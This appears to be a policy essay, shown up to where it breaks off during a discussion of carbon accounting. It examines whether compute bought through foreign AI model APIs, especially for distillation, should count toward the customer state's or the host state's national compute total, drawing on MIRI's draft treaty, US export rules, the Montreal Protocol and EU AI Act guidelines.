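# Should AI model API use count toward the customer's national compute total?

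## What an API call buys and what a national compute account records

A model API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests to an AI model on the provider's chips and gets back only the model's output. Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes it in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* as the standard way for businesses to reach commercial models. The connection runs over the internet, so a lab can use computing power in another country without owning or renting any chips.

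Compute is the calculation that AI chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. A national compute account would record the AI compute charged to one state, which other states could check against a treaty limit or a declaration. No treaty requires such an account yet. If one did, its drafters would have to decide which state's account should include an API call.

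### One request, there and back

Suppose a lab in country A wants a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Its software sends a short message to a model provider in country B. The message contains the problem, the name of the model, and a secret key that identifies the account to bill. The provider's software checks the key and passes the request to a data centre with free capacity, which may be in country C.

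There the text is split into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The chips hold the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during earlier training. They use these numbers and the tokens to calculate which token should come next, add it to the text, and repeat the calculation for each further token of the answer. The finished text then travels back to the lab, and the provider bills for the tokens read and written.

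The lab now has only a page of text. The weights never left the provider's machines. Toner puts the weights file of a leading model at several terabytes. A thief who copied it could run the model at will, modify it and build on it, whereas an API customer has to pay for each answer, and the provider can close the account. The lab also had no chips to itself while it waited, since providers commonly process many customers' requests together on the same hardware. The bill shows tokens, and the customer usually lacks the information about the model and the data centre needed to convert them into FLOP or chip-hours.

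### Four ways to use chips in another country

An API call gives the customer less control than some other arrangements that people also call "the cloud". The table orders these arrangements from most to least control over the chips. Fine-tuning, in the second row, means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

| Arrangement | What the customer decides | What the customer takes away |
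|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Which programs run, up to a full training run | Everything the programs produce, including the weights of a new model |
| Fine-tuning a provider's model on its servers | The training examples and a few settings | As a rule, access to an adjusted model whose weights stay with the provider |
| Calling a model API | The requests, and what happens to the answers | Text |
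| Using a finished application | What to type or click | Text or a completed task, inside the provider's product |

Renting chips is close to owning them, because a lab that rents a thousand chips abroad for three months can train a model on them from scratch and take the weights home. With hosted fine-tuning, the foreign chips still do the training at the customer's request, but the customer never holds the resulting model. An ordinary API call involves no training by the provider. Any training happens later, on the customer's own chips, using the text it bought. The distinction between an API and an application is less sharp than in the table, because a customer can also copy answers out of a chat window, by hand or with a script.

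### Training on bought answers

Training adjusts a model's weights by exposing it to data. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, and every API call is inference. Distillation connects the two by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers described the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and labs now routinely apply it to their own products. Google, for instance, distills its larger Gemini models into the lighter Gemini Flash models. Toner notes that one common use today is making synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates instead of data collected from people or the world.

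A lab can buy 100,000 worked solutions by sending that many mathematics problems to a foreign API and storing the responses. It may discard solutions whose final answer is wrong. It then trains its own model to reproduce the rest token by token, and that model picks up some of the foreign model's way of laying out a problem and working through it.

If each solution runs to 2,000 tokens, the full set holds 200 million. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, so one pass through that set by a student with 30 billion weights takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a fifth of what Heim and Koessler's single chip can do in a week, and it is the only computation done on the lab's own hardware. The chips abroad wrote the solutions, and the provider had already used much more compute to train the teacher.

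OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported that Chinese companies have used their services for distillation, in breach of their terms. Toner cautions that distillation can only be part of a longer training process and cannot copy a whole model, and that public information does not show how much it has helped.

An API call whose output helps build another model is development use. Any other call, such as one to draft a letter or answer a customer, is ordinary use. The same request can be either, since a schoolteacher preparing a lesson might buy the same solution that a lab buys to help build a model.

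### Why a state would keep such an account

The case for counting compute starts with training. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without seeing trade secrets. They call it an imperfect proxy, good for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of inference compute, as well as training compute, among the things states might want to verify about one another.

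In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that includes specific numbers. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run the inspections. The researchers say that the political will for it does not exist.

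Their draft sets three limits:

- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is training that comes after a model's first large run, and the term also covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement.
- It requires a report and prior approval for any permitted run above 10²² FLOP. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site.

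Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Both this threshold and the 10²⁴ FLOP limit are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the 10²⁴ limit costs around a million dollars.

The draft enforces the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares to the equipment of a well-funded university lab, must move into a declared and monitored facility. Within 120 days, each state must submit a register of these clusters with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and then update it at least every 90 days. A state must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. The technical body tracks new chips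 from the factory onwards. At the declared sites, it can use inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to confirm that nobody is training in secret.

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, the student in the example above would finish its pass through the bought solutions in under forty minutes, and that run on its own would be far too small to prompt an inspection.

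The register is the closest thing in the draft to a national compute account, and it lists hardware by place. The draft does not set a total for any state. Its FLOP limits apply to each training run separately, and its closest provision to an aggregate cap is a power to limit the yearly production of AI chips. Anyone who wants national totals would have to add them to the draft's system and decide what to count.

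### What the draft says about bought outputs

Almost nothing. The word "distillation" does not appear in it, and no article deals with outputs that a lab buys from someone else's model.

The definitions largely settle the question by default. Article II defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights). Writing solutions doesn't change the teacher's weights, whether it writes 100,000 or 100 billion, so this work falls outside the FLOP limits. Article II lists "data generation" among the methods developers use to create frontier models, but no article attaches a FLOP count to it. By contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute.

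In reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The draft names reinforcement learning as training, so the compute used to write those attempts would presumably count toward the national total. Oddly, the compute used to write similar attempts does not count if the customer buys them from a foreign API.

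No provision requires adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's, though a few are relevant. For a run above 10²² FLOP, the lab must show inspectors all its training data, so they would see the bought solutions and could ask where the data came from. The technical body also keeps a list of permitted training techniques for such runs and could presumably leave distillation off it. The commentary on Article VI raises the possibility of barring countries outside the agreement from renting chips or using model APIs, which would cut off access without counting any compute.

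The draft covers rented chips more fully than bought inference, at least by implication. Article IV makes each state answerable for training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Read literally, this makes a lab's home state responsible even when the lab trains on rented chips abroad, while the host state must still declare the chips and open them to inspection. The commentary on Article VIII, which restricts research, discusses a harder case in which a company in one country hires someone in a second country who operates chips in a third. Each state must then prevent the part that happens under its own jurisdiction. The draft has no equivalent rule for bought inference. The chips that produced the answers appear on the host state's register, and the customer's state records nothing.

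This omission looks partly deliberate. Scher and colleagues say they built the framework around training and that controls on inference would need more invasive measures. They also want people to keep using existing AI services, which means running models trained before the agreement, many of them with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A lab could therefore buy answers from a teacher model well above the ceiling and use them to train a student model below it.

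How much that matters depends on how far good data can substitute for compute. MIRI concedes that better data often yields a more capable model for fewer FLOP, and describes its ceiling as a gamble that rests partly on the quality of data available before the agreement. During a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined this weakness in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The worry, which goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord, is that a model could use a lot of inference compute to write excellent training data, a developer could train a better model of similar size on that data, and the better model could then repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found that the preconditions for this loop exist. The cost of running a standard set of AI tests at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold a year, and developers increasingly build smaller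 models that are cheap to run. The loop itself does not show up in the data, and Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence circumstantial, which seems right.

### Three states, one call

In the example, the lab is in country A, the provider in country B and the chips in country C. Each country's compute account could plausibly include the call.

Country C is the host state, where the chips draw their power and an inspector could examine them in person. Country B is home to the company that holds the weights, decides who gets an account and collects the money. Country A is the customer state, where the lab or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips already uses that headquarters test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The world total counts the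 same operations three times if all three states record the call, and omits them if each state assumes another has recorded it.

The purpose of the call complicates the accounting further. When an insurer in country A has a foreign model summarise its claims, the compute produces a summary but no new model. When the lab buys its 100,000 solutions, part of what the foreign chips produced ends up in a model that the lab owns and can run at home indefinitely. The same rule may not suit both cases. Which of the three states should count the call's compute in its national total, and should the answer change when the output is used to train another model?

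## The case for leaving API calls on the host state's account

The simplest rule counts the whole call toward the total of country C, where the chips run, and none of it toward the total of the lab's own state. MIRI's draft has this effect by default because its register lists hardware by location. There is also a decent case for choosing the rule deliberately.

A lab that buys 100,000 worked solutions through an API receives only the solutions. It cannot choose which program runs on the provider's chips or use those chips for other work. If it had hired mathematicians to write the same solutions, nobody would add anything to its state's compute total, even though the training set might be just as good. Nobody counts the computing behind other imports either, such as the weather forecasts that airlines buy from operators of foreign supercomputers or the crash simulations that car makers buy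 from foreign engineering firms. Anyone drafting a rule that counts the computing behind a page of text would have to explain why it leaves out the computing behind a forecast.

The comparison fits ordinary use better than development use. A lab that trains a model on bought answers is using them as an input, as a baker uses a miller's flour. Calling the answers a product therefore doesn't settle whose total should include the compute used to produce them. The stronger arguments for counting it toward the host state's total are practical.

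Country C can send an inspector into the data centre, check serial numbers against the register, read the power meter and, if necessary, cut the electricity. Country A can do none of this. If the call counted toward country A's total, its government would answer for operations it could not observe, relying on figures from a provider in country B. Those figures might put it over a treaty limit. Country A could regulate what its own labs buy, but not the chips. Country C could then remove the work from its own account, which would give it less reason to monitor the machines on its territory.

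The arithmetic also favours the host state. Let H be the compute that the chips on a state's territory perform in a year, X the part of H that foreign API customers buy, and M the compute that the state's own customers buy through APIs abroad. A host account records H. A customer account records H − X + M, the same arithmetic that consumption-based carbon accounts apply to emissions. Both methods give the same world total as long as every X in one state's books matches an M in another's. Suppose that chips in country A perform 40 million chip-hours, chips in country C perform 100 million, and labs in A buy 10 million of C's:

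| Method (millions of chip-hours) | Country A | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host account | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Customer account, both states record the whole sale | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Customer account, country A learns of only 6 of the 10 | 46 | 90 | 136 |

The errors would tend to make the combined total too low. Country C lowers its figure by reporting every foreign sale, while country A lowers its figure by missing some purchases, which are easy to miss when a lab buys through a reseller or a subsidiary in another country. In the last row, 4 million chip-hours appear in no country's account. The two states could agree to use C's sales records for both accounts, but then A would have to trust C's count of A's use.

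Any rule that assigns each API call to exactly one state avoids double counting, so that alone is not a reason to choose the host. Counting calls toward the host's total does, however, require less information than counting them toward the customer's. The host's total requires only a measurement of chips that an inspector can visit, while customer totals also require dividing that measurement correctly among thousands of buyers.

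### What American law has treated as an export

American export law has dealt since 2009 with the related question of whether a foreigner's remote use of a computer counts as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology, answered it. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A company might therefore need a licence to ship a chip to some country, while a data centre elsewhere needed none to let customers in that country use the same chip over the internet.

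BIS took a similar view of hosted software. If a company kept a program on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, no export took place, provided that they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A model API fits this description closely. The weights stay on the server, and the customer gets output. (An answer that itself contained controlled technology, such as the design of a restricted component, would be a different matter.)

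Still, these opinions depend on whether an item crossed a border, which is not quite the information needed for a compute account, because a chip can stay in one country while someone abroad benefits from its work.

For a few months in 2025, the United States also had something close to national compute accounts on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days, set quotas for AI chip exports to individual countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 GPUs. TPP (total processing performance) is the export-control measure of a chip's speed, calculated by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation.

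The quotas counted chips by the country that received them, so a lab that bought API calls served from chips in another country used none of its own country's quota. The framework did cover exports of finished models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud providers were to ask in some cases whether a customer meant to export the model and, if necessary, apply for a licence. BIS never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

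### The remote access rule of November 2026

The rule that ended the quotas, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also changed the treatment of rented chips. Since it took effect on 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 state. Country Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China.

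"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 GPUs at the 15,800 TPP per GPU implied by Perkins Coie's figures. That is far above the 16 H100s at which cluster monitoring would start under MIRI's draft. TPP is a measure of speed, so the threshold, unlike a FLOP limit, depends on how much capacity the data centre makes available at one time. A company that used 700 such GPUs for ten years would stay under it.

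The headquarters test assigns a customer to the country where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If a lab in Beijing owns a firm in Singapore, and the Singapore firm rents chips in Malaysia, the customer counts as Chinese. BIS has applied the same test to chip sales since November 2023. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency issued guidance in May 2026 confirming to a confused industry that the test still applied. Data centres must also check whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly.

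A company cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several networked sites, because the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the computing they sell to customers from the listed countries separate. If chips arrive for a permitted purpose and the data centre later starts serving a Chinese lab above the threshold, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point.

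Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and those without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.

American law no longer goes by the location of the chips when a customer rents them, which is a real setback for the host-state view. But the rule doesn't count any compute as China's, and although it depends on the customer's nationality, it is still enforced where the chips are. The data centre operator needs the licence, and Commerce puts pressure on host states by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements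 among the possible penalties.

### Does an API provide compute "to or for" its customer?

BIS describes the new control's trigger as "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power, which the data centre provides "to or for" a company headquartered in a listed country. Neither that description nor the rule's summary mentions model APIs, so the wording does not settle how to treat API calls.

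An API call counts on a broad reading of the rule. When a provider's chips generate 100,000 solutions for a lab in Beijing, they are computing for that lab, and "indirect access" seems broad enough to include sending requests through a provider's software. BIS also says that it wants to restrict computing power sufficient for "training or running" advanced models, so it is plainly concerned with inference. The exception for recommender systems also supports this reading. Ranking posts and products for users is inference, and BIS would have had less reason to exempt it if the rule covered only training.

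On a narrow reading, the rule applies only if the data centre provides computing power, whereas an API customer receives text. BIS says that it wants to limit companies' ability to "access significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors remotely, including through connected cloud computing". (SI stands for super intelligence, which a presidential order has substituted for the term AI.) Someone who sends a question to a chatbot company does not have access to semiconductors in any ordinary sense. Wiley Rein conclude that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it, so the old opinions on hosted software may still protect API sales.

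In its 2025 conditions for approved foreign data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that API access to models and rented computing for inference "are not prohibited", and would become so only if the United States imposed equivalent restrictions on computing at home. An advocate of the narrow reading can argue that BIS would therefore have named APIs in the new control if it had meant to restrict them. An opponent can reply that BIS gave express permission in 2025 and did not repeat it alongside the new control. Both arguments are weak because the 2025 sentence also permitted rented inference, which the new rule appears to restrict above the threshold, so BIS's thinking had clearly changed.

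The broad reading is hard to apply to shared hardware. A provider's chips may process requests from a Chinese lab, a Danish hospital and a schoolteacher in the same batch, and TPP provides no method for dividing a chip among them. If companies headquartered in China buy 1% of the output of 100,000 GPUs, a proportional split gives them the equivalent of 1,000, which is over the threshold. If only capacity set aside for a customer counts, the same companies have none. An API provider that sends each request to whichever site has spare capacity may also be running "linked data centers", in which case the calculation would cover its whole network.

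The narrow reading also has a hard case, in which a provider reserves 1,000 GPUs for one lab, loads a model of the lab's choosing, and gives the lab access only through an API. The lab can't log in to the machines, but it has their full capacity all day. Treating this as a product rather than a rental would make the threshold very easy to avoid. It seems most sensible for the rule to cover capacity that a provider reserves for one customer and exclude capacity that all customers share. BIS does not make this distinction in its description of the control.

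The drafters' intent is also harder than usual to guess. Commerce attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Companies can ask for a clearer answer in public comments until 19 January 2027.

### The Montreal Protocol and goods made with CFCs

The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to decide whose account should include a substance used to make an import. The treaty committed its members to phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 1 defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so if France made a tonne of CFCs and shipped it to Ghana, the tonne counted toward Ghana's consumption.

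This is not a precedent for charging the customer's state, because the same article does not count a controlled chemical as an import if it is already inside a manufactured product, other than a container for transporting or storing it. CFCs shipped in a drum counted as an import, but those in a refrigerator's cooling circuit stayed on the account of the country that filled it.

Electronics factories used a solvent called CFC-113 to wash circuit boards, and the finished boards contained none of it. The boards are the nearest equivalent to an API answer, which takes compute to make but contains none. Under the treaty's definition, the CFC-113 counted toward the total of the country where the boards were washed.

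The negotiators considered restricting such goods, but only those from countries outside the treaty. In 1991 the members agreed to ban imports from non-members of listed products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. Article 4 also required them to determine by 1 January 1994 whether it was feasible to ban or restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. In Bangkok in November 1993, they decided that it was not. The usual explanation is that the solvent evaporates, so a customs officer cannot readily tell a board washed in CFC-113 from one washed in something else. The treaty's growing membership and the decline of CFCs then made the question less pressing.

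The Montreal Protocol is a successful precedent that could reassure drafters of a compute treaty. It counted CFCs in the country that used them, and did not count finished goods made with them. From 1993, a country that exported CFCs to a non-member could no longer subtract them from its own consumption. A compute treaty could likewise leave calls from non-member states on the host's account, so that compute sold abroad would still be counted.

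But "not feasible" partly reflected how much trouble the members were willing to take. From 1990, the United States taxed imported products made with ozone-depleting chemicals, including electronics that no longer contained any. Importers who didn't know how much of the chemicals had been used could rely on standard figures for each type of product. A treaty could set similar standard figures for tokens, with similar inaccuracies.

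The parallel also fails for a more basic reason, which is that bought answers can help a lab build another AI model, whereas a circuit board does not help its buyer make CFCs. The account exists to restrain the development of such models. A kilogram of CFCs also does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it, so the negotiators could concentrate on the world total, but governments care a great deal about which country ends up with AI capability.

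The Protocol contains a precedent for making the charge depend on purpose. Its definition of production excludes any amount used entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. CFC accountants therefore had to find out what a batch was for, and a compute treaty could similarly distinguish ordinary use from development use. This precedent helps the other side of the argument, but only if someone can establish what an API customer does with the answers.

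### If rental closes and APIs stay open

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). If the narrow reading is right, one of those loopholes is still open. A Chinese lab might, for example, rent 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia to write synthetic data with a freely downloadable model. Once the data centre needs a licence to keep serving the lab, the lab can send the same prompts to a company that offers the same model through an API. Similar chips may then produce much the same data, and the main change is that the lab pays by the token instead of by the chip-hour.

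If a treaty counted rented chips toward the customer state's total but API calls toward the host's, every lab near its limit would have a reason to switch from renting chips to buying API calls. This is the most serious objection to leaving API calls on the host's account. The rule is too new for anyone to know how much business it has moved.

Only some of the work can move from rented chips to an API. An ordinary API can't be used to train a model from scratch, so a lab that loses its rented chips can no longer do that abroad. Inference can move, but the API provider sees the requests and can close the account, whereas a company renting out bare chips may know little about what runs on them. Drafters could also treat reserved capacity as rental, which would deal with the most blatant substitutes.

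The rest of the reply depends on whether the host has a limit. Under export controls alone it has none, and a provider can devote as many chips to foreign API customers as it can buy. Under a treaty with national limits, every call uses up some of the host's allowance. If countries A and C have limits of 40 million and 100 million chip-hours, and C sells 10 million to labs in A, C has 90 million left for everyone else. The world total stays at 140 million however many labs switch from rental to APIs, and C can stop selling if it regrets the sale.

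That answer is complete if the treaty is meant to hold down the world's total compute, but not if it is meant to keep rivals level. Country A's labs can now use 50 million chip-hours, while its account shows 40 million. Country C agreed to the sale and was paid for it, but Country D, which accepted a limit of 40 million because A had accepted the same limit, had no say.

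## The case for charging API compute to the customer's state

Country D's complaint is reasonable, because a limit on the chips inside a country restrains its labs only if they do their computing there. A's limit allows its labs 40 million chip-hours a year. If they can buy another 10 million or 60 million from country C, D can inspect every chip in A, find A's declaration correct and still badly underestimate what those labs can build.

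Labs can sometimes move nearly all of their training compute abroad, because generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned by playing against itself. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that the program used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. If DeepMind had bought the moves from abroad, more than 99% of this compute would have counted toward another country's total.

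AlphaGo Zero could not have learned this way because it needed moves from its own latest version, which no outside supplier had, but a lab that wants worked mathematics solutions can buy them from anyone with a good model. The ratio is much lower if the model writes each solution only once, and it rises with the size of the teacher and the number of answers the lab discards.

Customers can also store the answers they buy. If A's labs buy 10 million chip-hours' worth of solutions every year, then after three years they hold the product of 30 million chip-hours. They keep all of it even if C regrets the trade and stops selling. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can store synthetic data and use it later to train different models.

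Host accounting also treats identical data differently depending on where a model generated it. If a lab in A generates its solutions at home, the chip-hours count toward A's total. If the lab buys the same solutions from C, A's total stays the same. Erben and colleagues warn against treating companies that generate synthetic data themselves differently from companies that buy it. They propose counting neither, which a company can do when adding up the FLOP behind a single model. A national account that measures chip-hours can't easily exclude data generated at home, because a meter on the chips doesn't distinguish that work from any other job. The simplest way to treat both alike is therefore to count the compute behind imported data toward the buyer's national total.

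### All API use, or only development use

The broad version of the rule counts the compute for every call that a customer in country A makes to a model abroad toward A's total. Its great advantage is that nobody has to find out what the answers were used for. It also suits a treaty meant to limit both how much AI a state can build and how much it can use. A ministry that runs thousands of AI agents on foreign chips to search for software flaws benefits from that compute even if it never trains a model.

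The broad version also charges A for API use by its hospitals, insurers and schools. Many countries have few AI chips and would import most of their AI services, so office work could use up their limits. D has little reason to care about this, since it can buy the same services.

The narrow version counts API compute toward the customer's national total only when it is used for development. This fits D's complaint much better, but someone has to establish who the customer is and what they use the model's answers for, which is hard enough to need separate treatment.

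Even in principle, it is not obvious which API calls count as development use. According to Erben and colleagues, when the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained its Tülu 405B model, it collected answers to a set of prompts from a pool of outside models as well as its own. Another capable model then graded the answers, and the grades determined which ones Tülu was trained to prefer. The grading calls were development use just as much as the calls that produced the answers, even though they returned only numbers.

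Code is a harder case. Suppose an engineer at a lab has a foreign model write the software that manages a training run. The code helps build another model, so it counts as development use, but none of it enters the training data. A treaty could reasonably limit the charge to outputs that a lab trains on or uses to grade its model during training. That would leave out help with code, which is growing, but it would give inspectors specific outputs to look for.

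### What European law counts

The EU already counts some of this compute when it regulates companies. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce any serious risks. Under *Recital 111*, the total includes the compute for any work done before release to make the model more capable, which covers fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data as well as pre-training.

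The recital does not distinguish between data from a company's own model and data from someone else's. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), the Commission's AI Office, which implements these rules, discussed developers that generate data with a model they did not build or obtain a dataset from a third party. It recognised that such a developer may be unable to calculate the compute used to produce the data, partly because it may not know how many answers the seller discarded. The AI Office proposed to accept a reasonable estimate if the developer documented its method.

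The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), does not repeat that passage and instead sets a general rule that a provider should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If the training data includes synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute that generated it, including the compute for discarded samples. For example, if a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

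This rule doesn't depend on who owns the model or the chips. On a natural reading, a lab that buys 100,000 solutions through an API and keeps them private must count the compute used to generate all of them, including those it discarded because their final answers were wrong.

Two exemptions narrow the rule considerably. Providers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. They also don't have to count the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation. A lab that buys solutions generated by a parent model therefore counts the compute used to generate them, but not the much larger amount used to train that model.

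The guidelines also accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, which leaves room for a sizeable error about bought data. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts only toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as the basis for its enforcement, which has included fines since August 2026.

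Erben and colleagues had instead advised leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count altogether. An auditor, they argue, would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. A developer cannot measure the compute used behind someone else's API. The compute used to produce an example also depends on how many attempts its maker rejected, so one solution may have taken ten tries and a nearly identical one a hundred. They mention UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers from 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute use is secret. They acknowledge that the recital favors counting such data.

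These are good reasons to expect rough numbers, but weaker reasons to enter zero, which is also an estimate and is certainly too low.

These European rules were written for companies rather than states. They count compute per model and place duties on the company that puts the model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The EU keeps no national compute totals, so when a lab in Beijing adds the compute used to produce data it bought to a model's total, the rules don't assign that compute to China or to the host state.

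### Counting everything upstream

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for laws that use cost or compute thresholds. The most important is to count everything a developer spends to produce the finished system, including queries to outside providers and the training of a teacher model. Otherwise a developer can make an expensive project look cheap. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its stronger R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute that trained R1.

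Casper and colleagues cite the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exempt the teacher's training.

They would also exempt the compute behind resources that already exist and are openly available, such as a free dataset or a model that anyone can download. Records of that compute are often poor, and everyone can use the resources anyway. Work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, would also be exempt, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it.

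Two of their remaining principles, which deal with bookkeeping, would be useful to a state. One is that developers should be able to estimate what they cannot measure, in an itemised report that an auditor can check. The other is that a law should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer that buys queries may not know how much compute they took but knows what it paid. Country A's government can read its own labs' invoices even though it cannot measure compute use in C's data centres.

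Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gives the broadest definition. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) counts every computation that could have changed a given output if its result had been different, and includes doubtful cases. Together these computations form the output's "compute causal graph". For one bought solution, the graph contains the operations that wrote it, those that trained the teacher, those that produced any synthetic data the teacher learned from, and so on backwards. Aguirre explicitly applies this to distillation, so a student's training compute includes the training of its teacher.

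The count stops where a person has made "a significant change to the input", which keeps it from extending back to every computer anyone ever used. But Aguirre doesn't define "significant", so it's unclear whether the teacher's compute would still count if a lab hired mathematicians to rewrite the solutions it bought. A lab near its limit would want even small changes to qualify as significant.

Another approach is to adjust the student model's own compute figure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. A regulator might then count a distilled model that took 10²⁴ FLOP as 10²⁵. The saving can be smaller. In one set of experiments the paper reports, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher,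 a 2.5-fold saving. With this method, A's government would not need to know anything about C's chips. But the method estimates the compute that a lab avoided using, which has no fixed relation to the compute that C supplied, so A's entry would not match anything in C's accounts.

Casper and colleagues wrote about developers, and Aguirre's caps apply to AI systems, not to countries. This matters because totals for individual models don't have to sum to the compute actually performed. Suppose a teacher model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and ten labs, each in a different country, distill it. If each student model's total includes all of the teacher's training compute, the ten totals include 10²⁶ FLOP of teacher training, ten times what the chips performed. That does no harm if the purpose is to identify capable models, but in national accounts it would charge ten states for one training run that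 the host state had already recorded.

A treaty could count a share of the teacher model's training compute toward each customer's state, but it would need a way to calculate that share. The Commission's approach is simpler: it counts the compute used to generate the purchased answers and leaves the teacher's training compute with the state where the training took place.

### How carbon accounts move a charge between countries

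Climate researchers have long had methods for counting emissions toward the country that uses a product instead of the country that makes it. Under the UN climate convention, each state reports the greenhouse gases released on its own territory. A consumption-based account subtracts the emissions from producing the state's exports and adds those from producing its imports. Counting API compute toward the customer's state makes the same adjustment.

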